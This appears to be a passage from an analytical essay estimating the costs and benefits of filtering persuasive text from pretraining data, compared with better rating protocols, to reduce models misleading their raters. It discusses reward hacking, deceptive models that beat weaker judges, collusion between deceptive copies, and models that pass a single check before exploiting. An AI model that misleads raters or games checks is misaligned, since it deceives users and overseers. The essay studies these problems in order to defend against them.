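With a delay of 40 steps, exploitation starts at step 90 and reaches its ceiling at step 190, just before training ends. The released model is as misleading as the unfiltered one, so *r* = 0. With a delay of 80 steps, exploitation starts at step 130 and reaches only 70% of its ceiling by the time training ends 70 steps later, so *r* = 30%. With a delay of 150 steps, exploitation would not start until step 200, when training ends, so *r* = 100%.

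Changing only the length of training gives very different results:

| Delay | *r* if training stops at step 100 | At step 200 | At step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 steps | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| 80 steps | 100% | 30% | 0% |
| 150 steps | 100% | 100% | 0% |

In the 200-step run, a delay of up to 50 steps doesn't reduce exploitation in the released model, because the unfiltered model reaches the ceiling 50 steps before the end. Each further step of delay adds one percentage point to *r*. In the 400-step run, the delay has to exceed 250 steps to reduce exploitation.

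These figures assume that the filter delays every kind of exploitation. If it delays only 12%, the middle guess for the widest scope, and 30% of that 12% is still missing when training stops, *r* is 0.12 × 0.3 = 3.6%.

A filter might also slow the rise in exploitation without delaying its start. If exploitation still began at step 50 but took 200 steps to reach its ceiling, it would be at 75% by step 200, so *r* would be 25%. A developer who recorded only the step at which exploitation first appeared would see no benefit, so it is better to measure exploitation at several points during training, in both a filtered and an unfiltered model.

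### When a temporary delay is still useful

A short delay is most useful when training is short. A developer who stops at step 100 gets an 80% reduction from a delay that would be worthless at step 200. Stopping early also limits exploitation without a filter, since an unfiltered model has reached only half its ceiling by step 100, but it gives up any genuine improvement from later steps.

This works only if the developer fixes the stopping point in advance. Many developers would rather continue until approval levels off. If the developer in the example stops 50 steps after that, the unfiltered model trains until step 200. With an 80-step delay, exploitation keeps raising approval until step 230, so training continues until step 280. The filtered model ends up just as misleading, after 80 more steps of training.

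A delay can also give monitors more time before exploitation becomes detectable, but it doesn't slow the rise that follows. Suppose a monitor detects exploitation at a tenth of its ceiling, and the developer needs another 40 steps to confirm the problem and stop training. With the unfiltered model, the warning comes at step 60 and training stops at step 100, when exploitation is at half its ceiling. An 80-step delay moves the warning to step 140 and the stop to step 180. The developer gains 80 steps of useful training, but exploitation still reaches half its ceiling. A filter that made exploitation rise half as fast would do better, because exploitation would reach only 30% of its ceiling before training stopped.

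Earlier warnings would help with or without a filter. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) tested a probe for signs that a model had learned to exploit its reward. On average, the probe's score crossed the warning threshold near step 124, and sustained hacking began near step 164. Those 40 steps would be enough for the developer in the example to confirm the problem before it became widespread. Nobody has tested whether the warning would come equally early in a model trained on filtered data.

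A delay can even be harmful if the developer checks only once. In the example, exploitation in the unfiltered model has reached 70% of its ceiling by step 120, and a competent test at that point should detect it. With an 80-step delay, exploitation in the filtered model hasn't started by then, so the model would pass the test and then climb to the same 70% by the end of training.

A delay also affects the ratings that a developer collects during training. If the developer uses those ratings to train later models, those models can learn from the misled raters' mistakes. In the 200-step run, a 40-step delay leaves the released model unchanged but reduces the number of misled ratings by 40%. An 80-step delay reduces it by about 75%. This benefit disappears if a fixed reward model does all the scoring, because the developer then collects no new ratings.

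Long or repeated training removes most of these benefits. If a developer trains the same model in five runs of 200 steps, even a 150-step delay is over by the middle of the second run. A new model pretrained on filtered data would start with the full delay, unless its data included many answers from earlier models that had learned to mislead raters. The academic experiments described here ran for 100 to 250 steps, so even the favourable result from Gandhi and colleagues doesn't show what would happen in a much longer commercial run.

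A reasonable guess is that about a third of the initial reduction would survive in a deployed model. The share could plausibly be as high as three-quarters if training is short and the missing habits stay missing, as they did in Llama, or as low as zero if training is long or example answers teach the skill again. If a third survives, the middle guesses for *r* fall to about 0.3% for the manuals filter, 1% for the research filter and 4% for the widest one. For a product with *p* = 1% and *h* = 5, the largest loss of usefulness worth accepting then falls to about 2, 5 and 20 good answers in 10,000, respectively.

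## What usefulness would filtering cost?

A persuasion filter is worth using only if it loses no more than about 2, 5 or 20 good answers in 10,000 for the three scopes, respectively. The actual loss would depend mostly on how many conversations draw on the removed text and how much worse the model handles them.

### Which conversations draw on the missing text?

Honest work often relies on the same skills as manipulation.

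| Ability | What it shares with manipulation | What a user might notice after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching | Finding the example that wins over a bored student | Explanations that are correct but hard to care about |
| Negotiation | Knowing how a first offer influences later ones | Salary advice that ignores who should name a number first |
| Advocacy | Making the strongest case for one side | A cover letter that lists jobs without saying why they matter |
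| Health advice | Getting people to change habits they enjoy | Facts about smoking but little help with quitting |
| Fiction | Writing characters who lie, flatter and bully | Villains who announce their plans |
| Recognising scams and propaganda | Knowing the tricks | No warning about the fake deadline in a text message |

The manuals filter would mainly affect the last row and some fiction. The research filter would also affect negotiation and health advice, and the widest filter could affect every row.

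Usage data give a rough idea of how common these tasks are. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* summarises a study that sorted ChatGPT conversations by topic. Practical guidance made up about 29% of use, and tutoring alone about 10% of all messages. In the year to mid-2025, writing fell from 36% to 24%, while seeking information rose from 14% to 24%.

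Writing and tutoring together come to 34%, a reasonable first estimate of the share that the widest filter could affect. It may be too high, because about two-thirds of the writing requests are to edit, translate or otherwise rework text the user supplied, and a filtered model can still make simple edits such as correcting punctuation. But the estimate also leaves out other requests the filter could affect, such as those from people who want a workout plan and need encouragement to stick to it.

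Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) sorts Claude conversations by what the user gets from them. The most common results are explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). These categories don't separate persuasive text from neutral text, since "documents and reports" could include both grant applications and stock counts.

On other tasks, the model would lose almost no usefulness. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*, coding made up 35% of Claude use in February 2026. In Anthropic's June figures, code and technical work made up only about a sixth of conversations, but those figures exclude Claude Code, the company's programming tool. A persuasion filter would therefore reduce the average usefulness of answers much less in a coding product than in a general chatbot.

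No published category of chatbot use matches the research filter or the manuals filter. I guess that 10% of a general chatbot's conversations draw on research about influence, and 1% on manipulation manuals.

### What toxicity filters cost

Filtering out weapons knowledge has had little effect on models' usefulness. Neither Chen and colleagues nor O'Brien and colleagues found a significant overall loss on general tests. Toxic text is more like persuasion, because both appear in many kinds of document, and removing it did make models less useful.

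In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on web text after removing documents that scored above a threshold for insults, threats, profanity and explicit content. They fine-tuned each model on a range of question-answering tests and compared its scores with those of a model trained on the full dataset.

| Training text removed | Change in average score (points) |
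|---|---|
| 2% | +0.2 |
| 5% | −0.7 |
| 14% | −1.2 |
| 24% | −2.0 |
| 39% | −2.7 |

Some of this loss may come from having less text, because the researchers didn't replace what they removed. But the kind of text also matters. A filter that removed the 9% of documents with the lowest quality scores raised the average by 2.5 points. In a different dataset, removing books, which were 7% of the text, lowered the average by 2.7 points. The strictest toxicity filter caused the same drop by removing 39%.

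A model might improve without millions of junk advertisements, but a persuasion filter would also remove speeches, essays and novels. Longpre and colleagues found that highly toxic documents scored higher for quality than less toxic ones, probably because many were books. Filtering out toxic documents can therefore remove high-quality writing, and the widest persuasion filter could do the same.

The loss can also be larger than average on the tasks that matter most here. When Longpre and colleagues removed a collection of biomedical papers, the average score fell by 1.2 points, but scores on biomedical questions fell by 5.8. But removing academic papers raised scores on academic questions by 2.2 points, perhaps because books and websites covered enough of the same material.

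These results suggest a loss of perhaps 5% on affected tasks for the widest filter and 2% for the research filter, whose subject matter also appears in ordinary news and business writing. Both figures are rough because the models were small and are now old, and because a two-point fall in a test score isn't the same as a 2% loss of value. Question-answering tests are also weak evidence of whether a model can coach a salesperson.

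### Filtering words instead of documents

A more precise filter could reduce these losses. An article about indoor farming may mention salmonella once, and a filter for medical text that works on whole documents must either discard the article or keep the mention. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed only the medical tokens. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve biology, the most closely related subject.

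The researchers began by labelling examples with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, each tending to respond to one theme. One Claude model described each feature, and another picked out the medical ones. After discarding features with unreliable descriptions, they had 600.

They labelled a token as medical if it activated at least two of these features unusually strongly (four standard deviations above the average). They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated any medical feature at all. This let them label the whole phrase "insert the catheter" rather than just "catheter".

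Running this procedure on an entire pretraining dataset would have cost too much, so the researchers trained a much smaller classifier on 8.2 million labelled tokens. It reached an F1 score of 0.89 on web text. During pretraining, they either replaced the tokens it flagged with a placeholder or let the model read them without learning to predict them.

Token filtering harmed performance on biology less than document filtering did, at every level of medical knowledge removed. The largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored at about chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They did slightly worse on biology and no worse on other subjects.

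The most striking result is a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown" on medical text:

slowdown = computation used to train the filtered model / computation an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well

An unfiltered model needed only 1/7,000 of the computation to do as well as the filtered one. Document filtering caused about a 30-fold slowdown, and both slowdowns grew with model size. A 7,000-fold slowdown can reflect a much smaller loss of knowledge. If each tenfold increase in computation lowered a model's prediction error by 10%, for example, the filtered model's error would be only about 50% higher.

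Such labels are probably feasible for research on influence, because terms such as "loss aversion" and "anchoring" are about as easy to recognise as medical ones. A token filter could remove the passage on anchoring from a business textbook while keeping the chapters on accounting. This might halve the usefulness lost to the research filter.

Persuasive writing is much harder to label. "Only three rooms left" is sales pressure on a booking site but useful information in a hotel manager's email.

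Rathi and Radford found that a classifier trained on labels for whole sentences or documents picked out medical tokens almost as well as one trained on labels for individual tokens. This is encouraging for persuasion, because labelling a sentence as persuasive is easier than deciding which of its words make it persuasive. However, they also found that even a small increase in labelling errors made filtering much less effective, and labels for persuasion would probably contain many more errors than labels for medicine. A stricter threshold could make up for poor labels in larger models, but it also did more damage to their other capabilities.

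Token filtering also preserves little of a document that is persuasive throughout. Removing every persuasive sentence from a campaign speech, for example, may leave almost none of the text.

### Would a filtered model still recognise manipulation?

A model that has read fewer scam scripts may be worse at warning people about scams. Longpre and colleagues found this tradeoff with toxicity. Their most heavily filtered models produced the least toxic text but were the worst at identifying toxic text, even after fine-tuning on labelled examples. The opposite filter, which removed the least toxic documents, produced the models that were best at identifying it.

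Missing more scams could greatly reduce the model's usefulness, because a missed scam does far more harm than an ordinary bad answer. Suppose one conversation in 20,000 involves a real scam that the user would fall for without a warning, and filtering makes the model miss an additional 2% of them. If each missed scam does as much harm as 200 good answers do good, the average loss per conversation is 0.00005 × 0.02 × 200 = 0.0002 good answers, or 2 per 10,000 conversations. With these invented numbers, missed scams alone would account for the largest loss of usefulness a developer should accept from the manuals filter.

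Filtering could also make bad behaviour harder to correct later. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from the forum 4chan, up to 25% of the total. They then used activation steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from a chosen concept as it writes. Training on more 4chan text made the models more toxic without steering, but with steering, models trained on some 4chan text were less toxic than models trained on none, at least up to a certain amount.

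The suggested explanation is that a model represents a concept more distinctly when it has seen more examples of it. If *v*ᵢ is a vector of length 1 that gives the direction in which a model represents feature *i*, Li and colleagues define that feature's entanglement as its largest overlap with any other feature:

entanglement of feature *i* = max |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ|, over all *j* ≠ *i*

A value near 1 means that changing one feature will also change another. In a tiny model that fit 12 features into 4 dimensions, the features with little training data were the most entangled, and adding data brought their values closer to the average of about 0.8. A model trained on few examples of manipulation might likewise represent it almost the same way as friendliness, so that suppressing one would damage the other.

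Rathi and Radford found the reverse for medicine. They trained their models to refuse health questions while answering ordinary ones. The model trained on data with medical tokens removed refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing more ordinary questions. But the model trained on data filtered by document refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

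They argue that refusing medical questions is easy for a filtered model because it only has to notice unfamiliar words. Their filtered models were worse at telling text on neurology from text on infectious disease, a task where all the words were unfamiliar. Recognising manipulation is more like this second task, because a charity appeal and a scam may use the same words and the model has to tell them apart. The toxicity results are therefore probably the better guide.

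### Persuasive models can help people find the truth

Filtering might also weaken debate, a method of supervising AI in which two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and a judge who knows less than they do picks one. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this method on the same collection of reading questions that Wen and colleagues used. Only the debaters could read the story, but a tool showed the judges which quotations came from it.

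The study compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question the model. That answer was wrong half the time.

| What the judge had | Accuracy of human judges | Accuracy of AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and two answers | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues then made the models more persuasive, mainly by generating several arguments and keeping the one that another model judged most convincing. With AI judges, more persuasive debaters led to more accurate decisions, because the added skill helped the debater with the correct answer more than its opponent. More persuasive consultants, which argued unopposed, led to less accurate decisions because the added skill was more useful for defending wrong answers.

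An ordinary chatbot is closer to a consultant than a debater, so this result supports the concern behind persuasion filtering. But if a developer relies on debate, filtering would also weaken the models that help its judges. When human judges chose the wrong answer in a debate, the most common cause was a weak argument from the debater defending the right answer.

That weakness was usually a poor choice of quotations, though, and choosing good ones depends more on understanding the story than on rhetoric, so filtering might do little damage to that skill. Khan and colleagues also caution that their results depend on verified quotations, without which a debater could invent a different story. A developer could keep an unfiltered model for debates and release a filtered one, but it would have to train both.

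### How broad would a useful filter have to be?

Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, has explained why the company didn't think filtering was the right way to keep models from helping with chemical and biological weapons. Removing only text directly about such weapons had a relatively small effect. Broader filters had mixed results, and an effective one would probably have had to remove so much biology and chemistry that the model became much less useful to scientists.

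Wei acknowledged that the balance could be different for other threats, including misalignment. For example, filtering out papers on how developers keep AI systems under control would affect few users. Persuasion data is a worse candidate for filtering than biology data, because far more people do persuasive writing, such as cover letters, than study biology.

Kyle O'Brien, of the *Deep Ignorance* team, replied that important evidence was missing. He asked how much useful knowledge Anthropic's filters had removed along with the dangerous knowledge, how sophisticated the filters were, and whether the company had run these experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones. He also asked what had replaced the removed documents. His team had found that adding more general biology text prevented most of the damage to harmless biology knowledge.

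As O'Brien points out, nobody outside Anthropic can check Wei's account. But the account conflicts less with the published research than it may seem to. Chen and colleagues' 33% reduction was a fall of only 2.9 percentage points, which someone trying to prevent weapons misuse could fairly call small.

Replacement text should help make up for what the research filter removes, since a developer could add more economic history or sociology. Persuasive writing in general is harder to replace. Extra encyclopaedia articles would keep the dataset the same size, but they wouldn't teach a model to write a wedding toast.

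O'Brien also proposed training two models from the same filtered base. Most people would use the filtered model. The developer would train a second copy on the removed text and offer it to registered users who need that knowledge, such as biologists.

This could work well for the research filter. Suppose the filter loses 20 good answers in 10,000, and 10 of those would have gone to marketers and negotiators, who send 5% of the messages. Giving them the second model cuts the loss to 10. If their conversations are otherwise typical, doing so gives up only 5% of the reduction in exploitation. Registration could also be much looser than for biology, because the filter is meant to stop the model misleading its own users, who could choose for themselves which model they wanted.

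Offering two models makes less sense with the widest filter, because about a third of conversations might need the unfiltered one. It would then be simpler to give everyone the unfiltered model.

### Direct costs

The developer also has to pay for classification, replacement text and possibly a new pretraining run.

Per parameter, running a model on a token takes roughly a third as much computation as training on that token. A classifier with 500 million parameters would therefore add about 0.2% to the computation needed to train a model with 100 billion parameters, even if the classifier read every document. Judging persuasion might require a larger classifier, and one with 10 billion parameters would add about 3%.

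If the filter removes 10% of a dataset of 10 trillion tokens, the developer has to find another trillion tokens or repeat some of the remaining text. Good new text may be scarce, so replacing what was removed could cost more than running the classifier.

If a developer wants to filter the data for a model it has already trained, the largest cost is a new pretraining run. Rathi and Radford found that filtering worked much less well if it started late in training, so adding a filter near the end is not a good substitute. A developer can avoid this cost by waiting for its next planned model.

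Small trial runs are cheap by comparison. Each model that Li and colleagues trained took less than 12 hours on 16 specialised chips, which would cost under $600 at an assumed price of $3 per chip per hour.

How much these costs matter depends on the number of answers a model gives. According to United Nations University, ChatGPT users were sending more than 2.5 billion messages a day, or over 900 billion a year. The table, which uses invented dollar costs, compares this with a small product that gives a million answers a day. It assumes that each model stays in use for a year and that a good answer is worth $5, or 15 minutes of someone's time at $20 an hour.

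| Direct cost | Good answers lost per 10,000, at 2.5 billion answers a day | At 1 million answers a day |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million to filter a planned run | 0.02 | 55 |
| $510 million to filter and repeat a run | 1.1 | 2,800 |

For the small product, even filtering a planned run costs more than the limit for any of the three filters.

### An estimate for each scope

The following estimates are for a general chatbot with enough users to make the direct costs negligible. They assume ordinary document filtering and a single model for all users. Like the earlier estimates of the initial reduction, they are judgements with 80% ranges.

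| Filter scope | Conversations affected | Value lost on them | Good answers lost per 10,000 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manuals of manipulation | 1% | 2% | 2 | 0–10 |
| Research on influence and cognitive bias | 10% | 2% | 20 | 4–60 |
| All persuasive writing | 35% | 5% | 175 | 50–450 |

The manuals filter reduces usefulness by about as much as its benefit justifies, and the loss would double if the invented scam example were accurate. The loss from the research filter is about four times its limit of 5. Token filtering and a second model might together bring it down to that limit, if each halved the loss. The loss from the widest filter is almost nine times its limit of 20, and even the low end of its range is above the limit.

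These figures would change with the product. In a coding assistant, perhaps 3% of conversations would need persuasive writing, mostly for things like product descriptions and emails. At the same 5% loss, the assistant would lose 15 good answers in 10,000 under the widest filter, instead of 175. A tool that writes sales copy would need persuasive writing in almost every conversation, and could lose as many as 500.

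## Could better rating protocols achieve the same reduction for less?

Better rating protocols could probably achieve the same reduction for less, at least for a product with many users, because the reduction is small. Depending on its scope, persuasion filtering would remove 0.3%, 1% or 4% of exploitation in the deployed model, according to the middle guesses, and lose about 2, 20 or 175 good answers in 10,000, respectively. A developer could instead give raters more time, better evidence, or a chance to see what happened after someone took the model's advice.

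### Changing what earns approval

Filtering changes what a model learns in pretraining, while a rating protocol changes which answers training rewards. Suppose raters accept 65% of wrong answers that contain an invented statistic and 41% of those that don't. If raters start checking statistics, that advantage disappears, and training no longer rewards inventing them, even if the pretraining data included many sales manuals.

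In the earlier example, where invented statistics become 10% more common with each training step, a filter that halves their starting rate delays their spread by about 7 steps. A rating protocol that halves their growth rate delays their rise from one answer in 1,000 to one in ten by 46 steps. A protocol that removes their advantage stops the growth.

Most studies of better rating protocols measure how often raters make mistakes, not how often a model trained on their ratings misleads people. The simplest way to estimate the second from the first is to assume that exploitation falls in proportion to rater errors. This may underestimate the reduction, since a model stops learning a tactic that no longer raises its ratings, or overestimate it, since a tactic that keeps even a small advantage can spread during long training.

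### More time, sources and expertise

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment by Wen and colleagues with longer time limits, but one detail suggests that more time alone isn't enough. They trained their task-specific reward model on judgements from people who had no time limit but could not read the passage, and the model trained with it still became much better at misleading raters. When Chandna and colleagues repaired the setup for ICLR Blogposts, their changes included giving the reward model the full passage, and reward hacking disappeared.

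Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence on time in *Human-AI Complementarity*, where people checked the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini models. In the first round, raters spent about 2.4 minutes on each sentence and judged 75.1% correctly. In a later round, raters from the same pool reached 82.7%, and the average time across that round's experiments was about 4.6 minutes. Errors fell by about 30%, which would give *r* = 30% under the simple conversion. But the raters had also had more practice, so the study can't separate the effects of practice and time.

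Paying several people to rate each sentence also reduced errors. In the first round, with an average of 5.5 raters per sentence, the majority vote was correct 80.6% of the time. This cut errors by 22% but cost more than five times as much.

Majority voting could backfire against a misleading model, because it makes a mistake less likely when fewer than half of raters would make it, but more likely when more than half would. If 41% of raters accept a wrong answer, a majority of five independent raters accepts it only 33% of the time. If 65% accept a more misleading one, the majority accepts it 76% of the time. Majority voting would therefore widen the more misleading answer's advantage from 24 points to 43, and training would favor that answer more strongly.

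Expertise has limits too. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024), OpenAI contractors reviewed code in which other contractors had hidden bugs. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review, but they caught far fewer of the bugs than an AI model did. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to short reviews, and also to gaps in the reviewers' knowledge of particular programming libraries and to the difficulty of the bugs. At $50 an hour, each review would cost about $42.

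### AI critics and fact-checkers

CriticGPT, the model that outperformed the reviewers, is a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to point out errors in code. Contractors added subtle bugs to ChatGPT's code and described each one. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI used feedback training to reward the kinds of critique they preferred. Like any model trained on approval, a critic trained this way might learn to mislead its raters, in this case by describing imaginary bugs convincingly. The contractors were harder to fool because they knew where the real bug was.

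McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called flawless, most of which weren't about code. When the critic reported a problem, they asked another person to review the answer using the critique. In 24% of those cases, that person found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without critiques, a second rater lowered the rating by a similar amount for only 6% of "flawless" answers.

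The comparison somewhat overstates the critic's advantage, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, while the 6% covers "flawless" answers in general. It also doesn't give a value for *r*, because nobody knows how many flaws both people missed, or how many of the flaws they found came from misleading answers rather than ordinary mistakes.

The critic also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints more often than people did. A rater who believes such a complaint rejects a good answer, which could make the trained model less useful. People working with CriticGPT made fewer false complaints than CriticGPT did alone, and their reviews were about as thorough. OpenAI considered it too expensive to test whether a model trained on the improved ratings would write better code.

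Jain and colleagues tested a fact-checking model in place of a critic. It splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations, and produces an explanation and a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as a measure of confidence. People, instead of the model, judged the 280 of 1,918 sentences where confidence was 62% or lower. On those sentences the model was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%.

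| Who judges the sentences | Accuracy | Fall in errors from human majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Human majority vote | 80.6% | – |
| AI fact-checker | 87.7% | 37% |
| AI, with people judging the uncertain cases | 89.3% | 45% |
| The same, with people also seeing the AI's evidence | 91.3% | 55% |

The simple conversion would give an *r* of up to 55%, with people judging only 15% of the sentences. But two-thirds of the improvement comes from letting the AI do most of the judging, and no model had been trained to score well with this fact-checker. Such training would reward any false claims the fact-checker tended to accept, so the reduction would probably shrink.

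The gain in the last row may not come entirely from the evidence either. Those raters could have taken part in earlier rounds, and they worked more slowly than the first group. In the final round, practised raters without any evidence brought the combined accuracy to 90.3%.

How much the fact-checking assistant showed people strongly affected their accuracy. On uncertain sentences that the assistant had judged correctly, people were right 71.3% of the time without help and 86% of the time when they saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict. But the same information made people significantly less accurate when the assistant was wrong, and overall they did no better than without help.

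Showing raters only search results and quotations worked better. Accuracy rose to 79.3% when the fact-checker was right and didn't fall when it was wrong. But by the final round, this evidence no longer helped, and showing the full output, including the verdict and confidence, made raters less accurate. A developer would have to keep testing whether the help it gave raters still worked.

### Rating after the consequences are known

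A shopper who is wrongly told that a television has 8K resolution may be happy with the advice until the television arrives. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) proposed collecting the rating after the user has seen the outcome. Waiting for real outcomes would be slow, and letting people act on bad advice could be unethical, so they used a language model to simulate what the user would do and what would happen next.

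The two kinds of rating differ in whose beliefs they depend on:

- immediate rating = expected value of the outcome, given what the user believes after the conversation
- hindsight rating = expected value of the outcome, given what the simulator believes

A chatbot can raise the immediate rating by making the user too optimistic, but this doesn't raise the hindsight rating if the simulator never sees the conversation. The simulator may still make mistakes, but the chatbot can't cause them, so training shouldn't reward exaggeration.

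Liang and colleagues trained small Llama models to advise shoppers. The chatbot could see each product's features, while the shopper had to ask about them. A larger Llama model played the shopper and simulated the outcomes during training. The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop in ten scenarios, half with a chatbot trained on immediate ratings and half with one trained on hindsight ratings.

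| Result | Immediate ratings | Hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A decision scored −1 if the shopper bought a product that lacked a feature they needed, and 0 if they bought nothing. A suitable purchase scored up to 1, depending on how its price compared with that of the cheapest suitable option.

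Regret, which the researchers measured by whether buyers wanted to return the product, fell by 64%. Of these studies, this one comes closest to measuring *r* directly, because the researchers trained a model under the new protocol and tested it on real people. If each regret rate covers 100 people, a rough 95% interval for the fall is 47% to 76%. The interval would be wider if the rates cover only buyers.

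Regret is only a proxy for exploitation, since some people would return a product even after honest advice. If 10% would, then regret caused by misleading advice fell from 54% to 13%, and *r* is 76%. The chatbot also became more useful, so *c* for this protocol may be negative before counting the cost of running the simulations.

The reduction would probably be smaller for a general chatbot. The shop rewarded lying unusually well because shoppers couldn't check anything for themselves, and every purchase had a clear outcome. On a separate test of sycophancy, the hindsight model scored 0.667, only 5% lower than the model trained on ordinary feedback, which scored 0.700. But ordinary feedback training had barely raised the score from 0.685, so there was little harm to undo.

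Hindsight also requires a simulator that can predict the outcome. For a question like "will this contract clause hold up in court?", the simulator would need to produce the answer that the rater lacks. Liang and colleagues expect problems with long chains of events to need more adaptive simulations.

### Scoring answers against other models' answers

Peer prediction avoids asking anyone whether an answer is true. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, score an answer by how much it helps another model, which they call the expert, predict what other models will answer:

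score = log Pr(other model's answer, given this answer) − log Pr(other model's answer)

An answer earns log 4, or about 1.4, if reading it raises the expert's probability for another model's answer from 2% to 8%. It loses about 0.7 if reading it lowers that probability from 2% to 1%. The idea is that someone who has solved a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong, while someone who hasn't solved it can't predict the correct solution.

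Under certain assumptions, no model gains by lying if the others are honest. The simplest version of the proof assumes that the models start with the same beliefs about what the others will answer. Qiu and colleagues show that the result can approximately hold without that assumption if the group of models is large and varied.

In the training experiment, they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores. This restored most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. Training on grades from an ordinary 7-billion-parameter AI judge worked less well.

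Peer prediction's main advantage is that it can work even when the deceptive model is stronger than the judge. In tests that compared honest and deceptive answers, ordinary AI judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, but peer prediction still worked when the deceptive model was over 100 times larger than the expert. A weak expert can't solve the problem alone, so it relies more on the answer it reads. A misleading answer therefore makes its predictions worse and earns a lower score.

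The pattern is uneven, though. An expert with 360 million parameters scored an honest 7-billion-parameter Qwen model above a deceptive version of it on 78.5% of questions, while a 3-billion-parameter expert did so on only 44.3%, worse than chance. Qiu and colleagues suggest testing several experts on questions with known answers to choose one. A developer with a strong judge it trusts may not need peer prediction. In one test, the largest ordinary judge's scores had a correlation of 0.24 with correctness, compared with 0.19 for the best peer prediction expert.

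Peer prediction also worked poorly on questions where rhetoric matters most. The correlation between average score and accuracy was about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, close to zero in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

Collusion is also a problem in feedback training, because copies of the same model may all learn the same trick. When two or more of four models were deceptive, one 7-billion-parameter expert scored deception higher than honesty. A much smaller expert did better when two were deceptive, but its results were mixed when three were.

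None of these results gives a value for *r*. The researchers trained or instructed most of their models to deceive, and they measured accuracy and honesty scores instead of how often people accepted wrong answers. They also tested the question-answering model from Wen and colleagues' experiment. Weak experts could again tell it from an honest model, but no people took part in that test either.

The method took 20 to 80 hours on a specialised chip to score two models on 37,000 questions, two to three times as long as an ordinary AI judge. At the earlier assumed price of $3 an hour, that costs less than one cent per question, whereas Wen and colleagues paid raters $1.50 for a wrong judgement about a passage and $3 for a correct one.

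### Automatic checks

A program can verify some answers without a judge by running a set of tests, checking that a booking exists, or confirming that a quotation appears in its source.

A weak check is easy to exploit. In one case from Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, the program the model wrote after feedback training passed every test a rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. The program it wrote for the same problem before that training passed 58.3% of the full set, but the rater could easily see its error.

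The models that Wen and colleagues rewarded for correctness misled raters far less often. This suggests that a thorough check could achieve a large *r*, though the comparison doesn't give a figure. When programs had to pass every test to earn a reward, raters also became more confident and better calibrated.

In the question-answering version, the reward covered only the chosen option, so training did nothing to improve the explanations. Raters often found the explanations unconvincing and said they were unsure, even though more of the answers were right. A developer that rewarded only what it could check might get a model that is more accurate but worse at explaining itself.

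Automatic checks would work mainly on the exploitation that persuasion filtering can't reach. By the earlier estimate, 40% of a general assistant's exploitation doesn't depend on argument. If checks covered half of that and caught 80% of what they covered, *r* would be 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 16%, four times the middle guess for the widest filter. The 50% and 80% figures are invented, but a developer could measure its own. Good tests take a lot of work to write, but a developer can reuse them on any number of answers to the same problem.

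### What extra rating time would cost

In this invented example, a developer collects 1.2 million ratings a year and pays raters $50 an hour. The hardest tenth, 120,000 items, take 10 minutes each. Doubling the time spent on those items adds 20,000 hours a year, which costs $1 million.

At the earlier value of $5 per good answer, that equals 200,000 good answers. The table compares this number with the usefulness that would be lost to each filter in a year, excluding the fixed cost of filtering.

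| Option | Yearly cost at 2.5 billion answers a day | At 1 million answers a day |
|---|---|---|
| Extra rating time | $1 million | $1 million |
| Manuals filter | $0.9 billion | $0.4 million |
| Research filter | $9 billion | $4 million |
| All persuasive writing | $80 billion | $32 million |

For the popular product, even the manuals filter, which is the narrowest, costs about 900 times as much as the extra rating time. It would still cost more if a good answer were worth only 5 cents, because it would lose about $9 million a year. The filter's cost grows with use because it loses a little on every answer, while the rating cost stays the same however many people use the model.

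Suppose the hardest tenth of items account for 30% of exploitation, and doubling the time spent on them prevents a fifth of that. Exploitation then falls by 6% (*r* = 6%), which is more than the middle guess for any filter. With *p* = 1% and *h* = 5, a reduction of 1.1% would justify the extra time for the small product, and almost any reduction would for the popular one.

The developer might still prefer the filter because the money to pay raters would come out of its own budget, whereas users would bear much of the loss from slightly worse answers, perhaps without noticing.

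### Where better rating falls short

Some raters can't judge a task even with help. In the DeepMind study, individual raters with the best form of assistance were still wrong 27% of the time on the uncertain sentences. A long legal argument or a new scientific claim would be harder to judge than those single factual sentences, and extra time wouldn't help a rater much if they didn't know what to look for.

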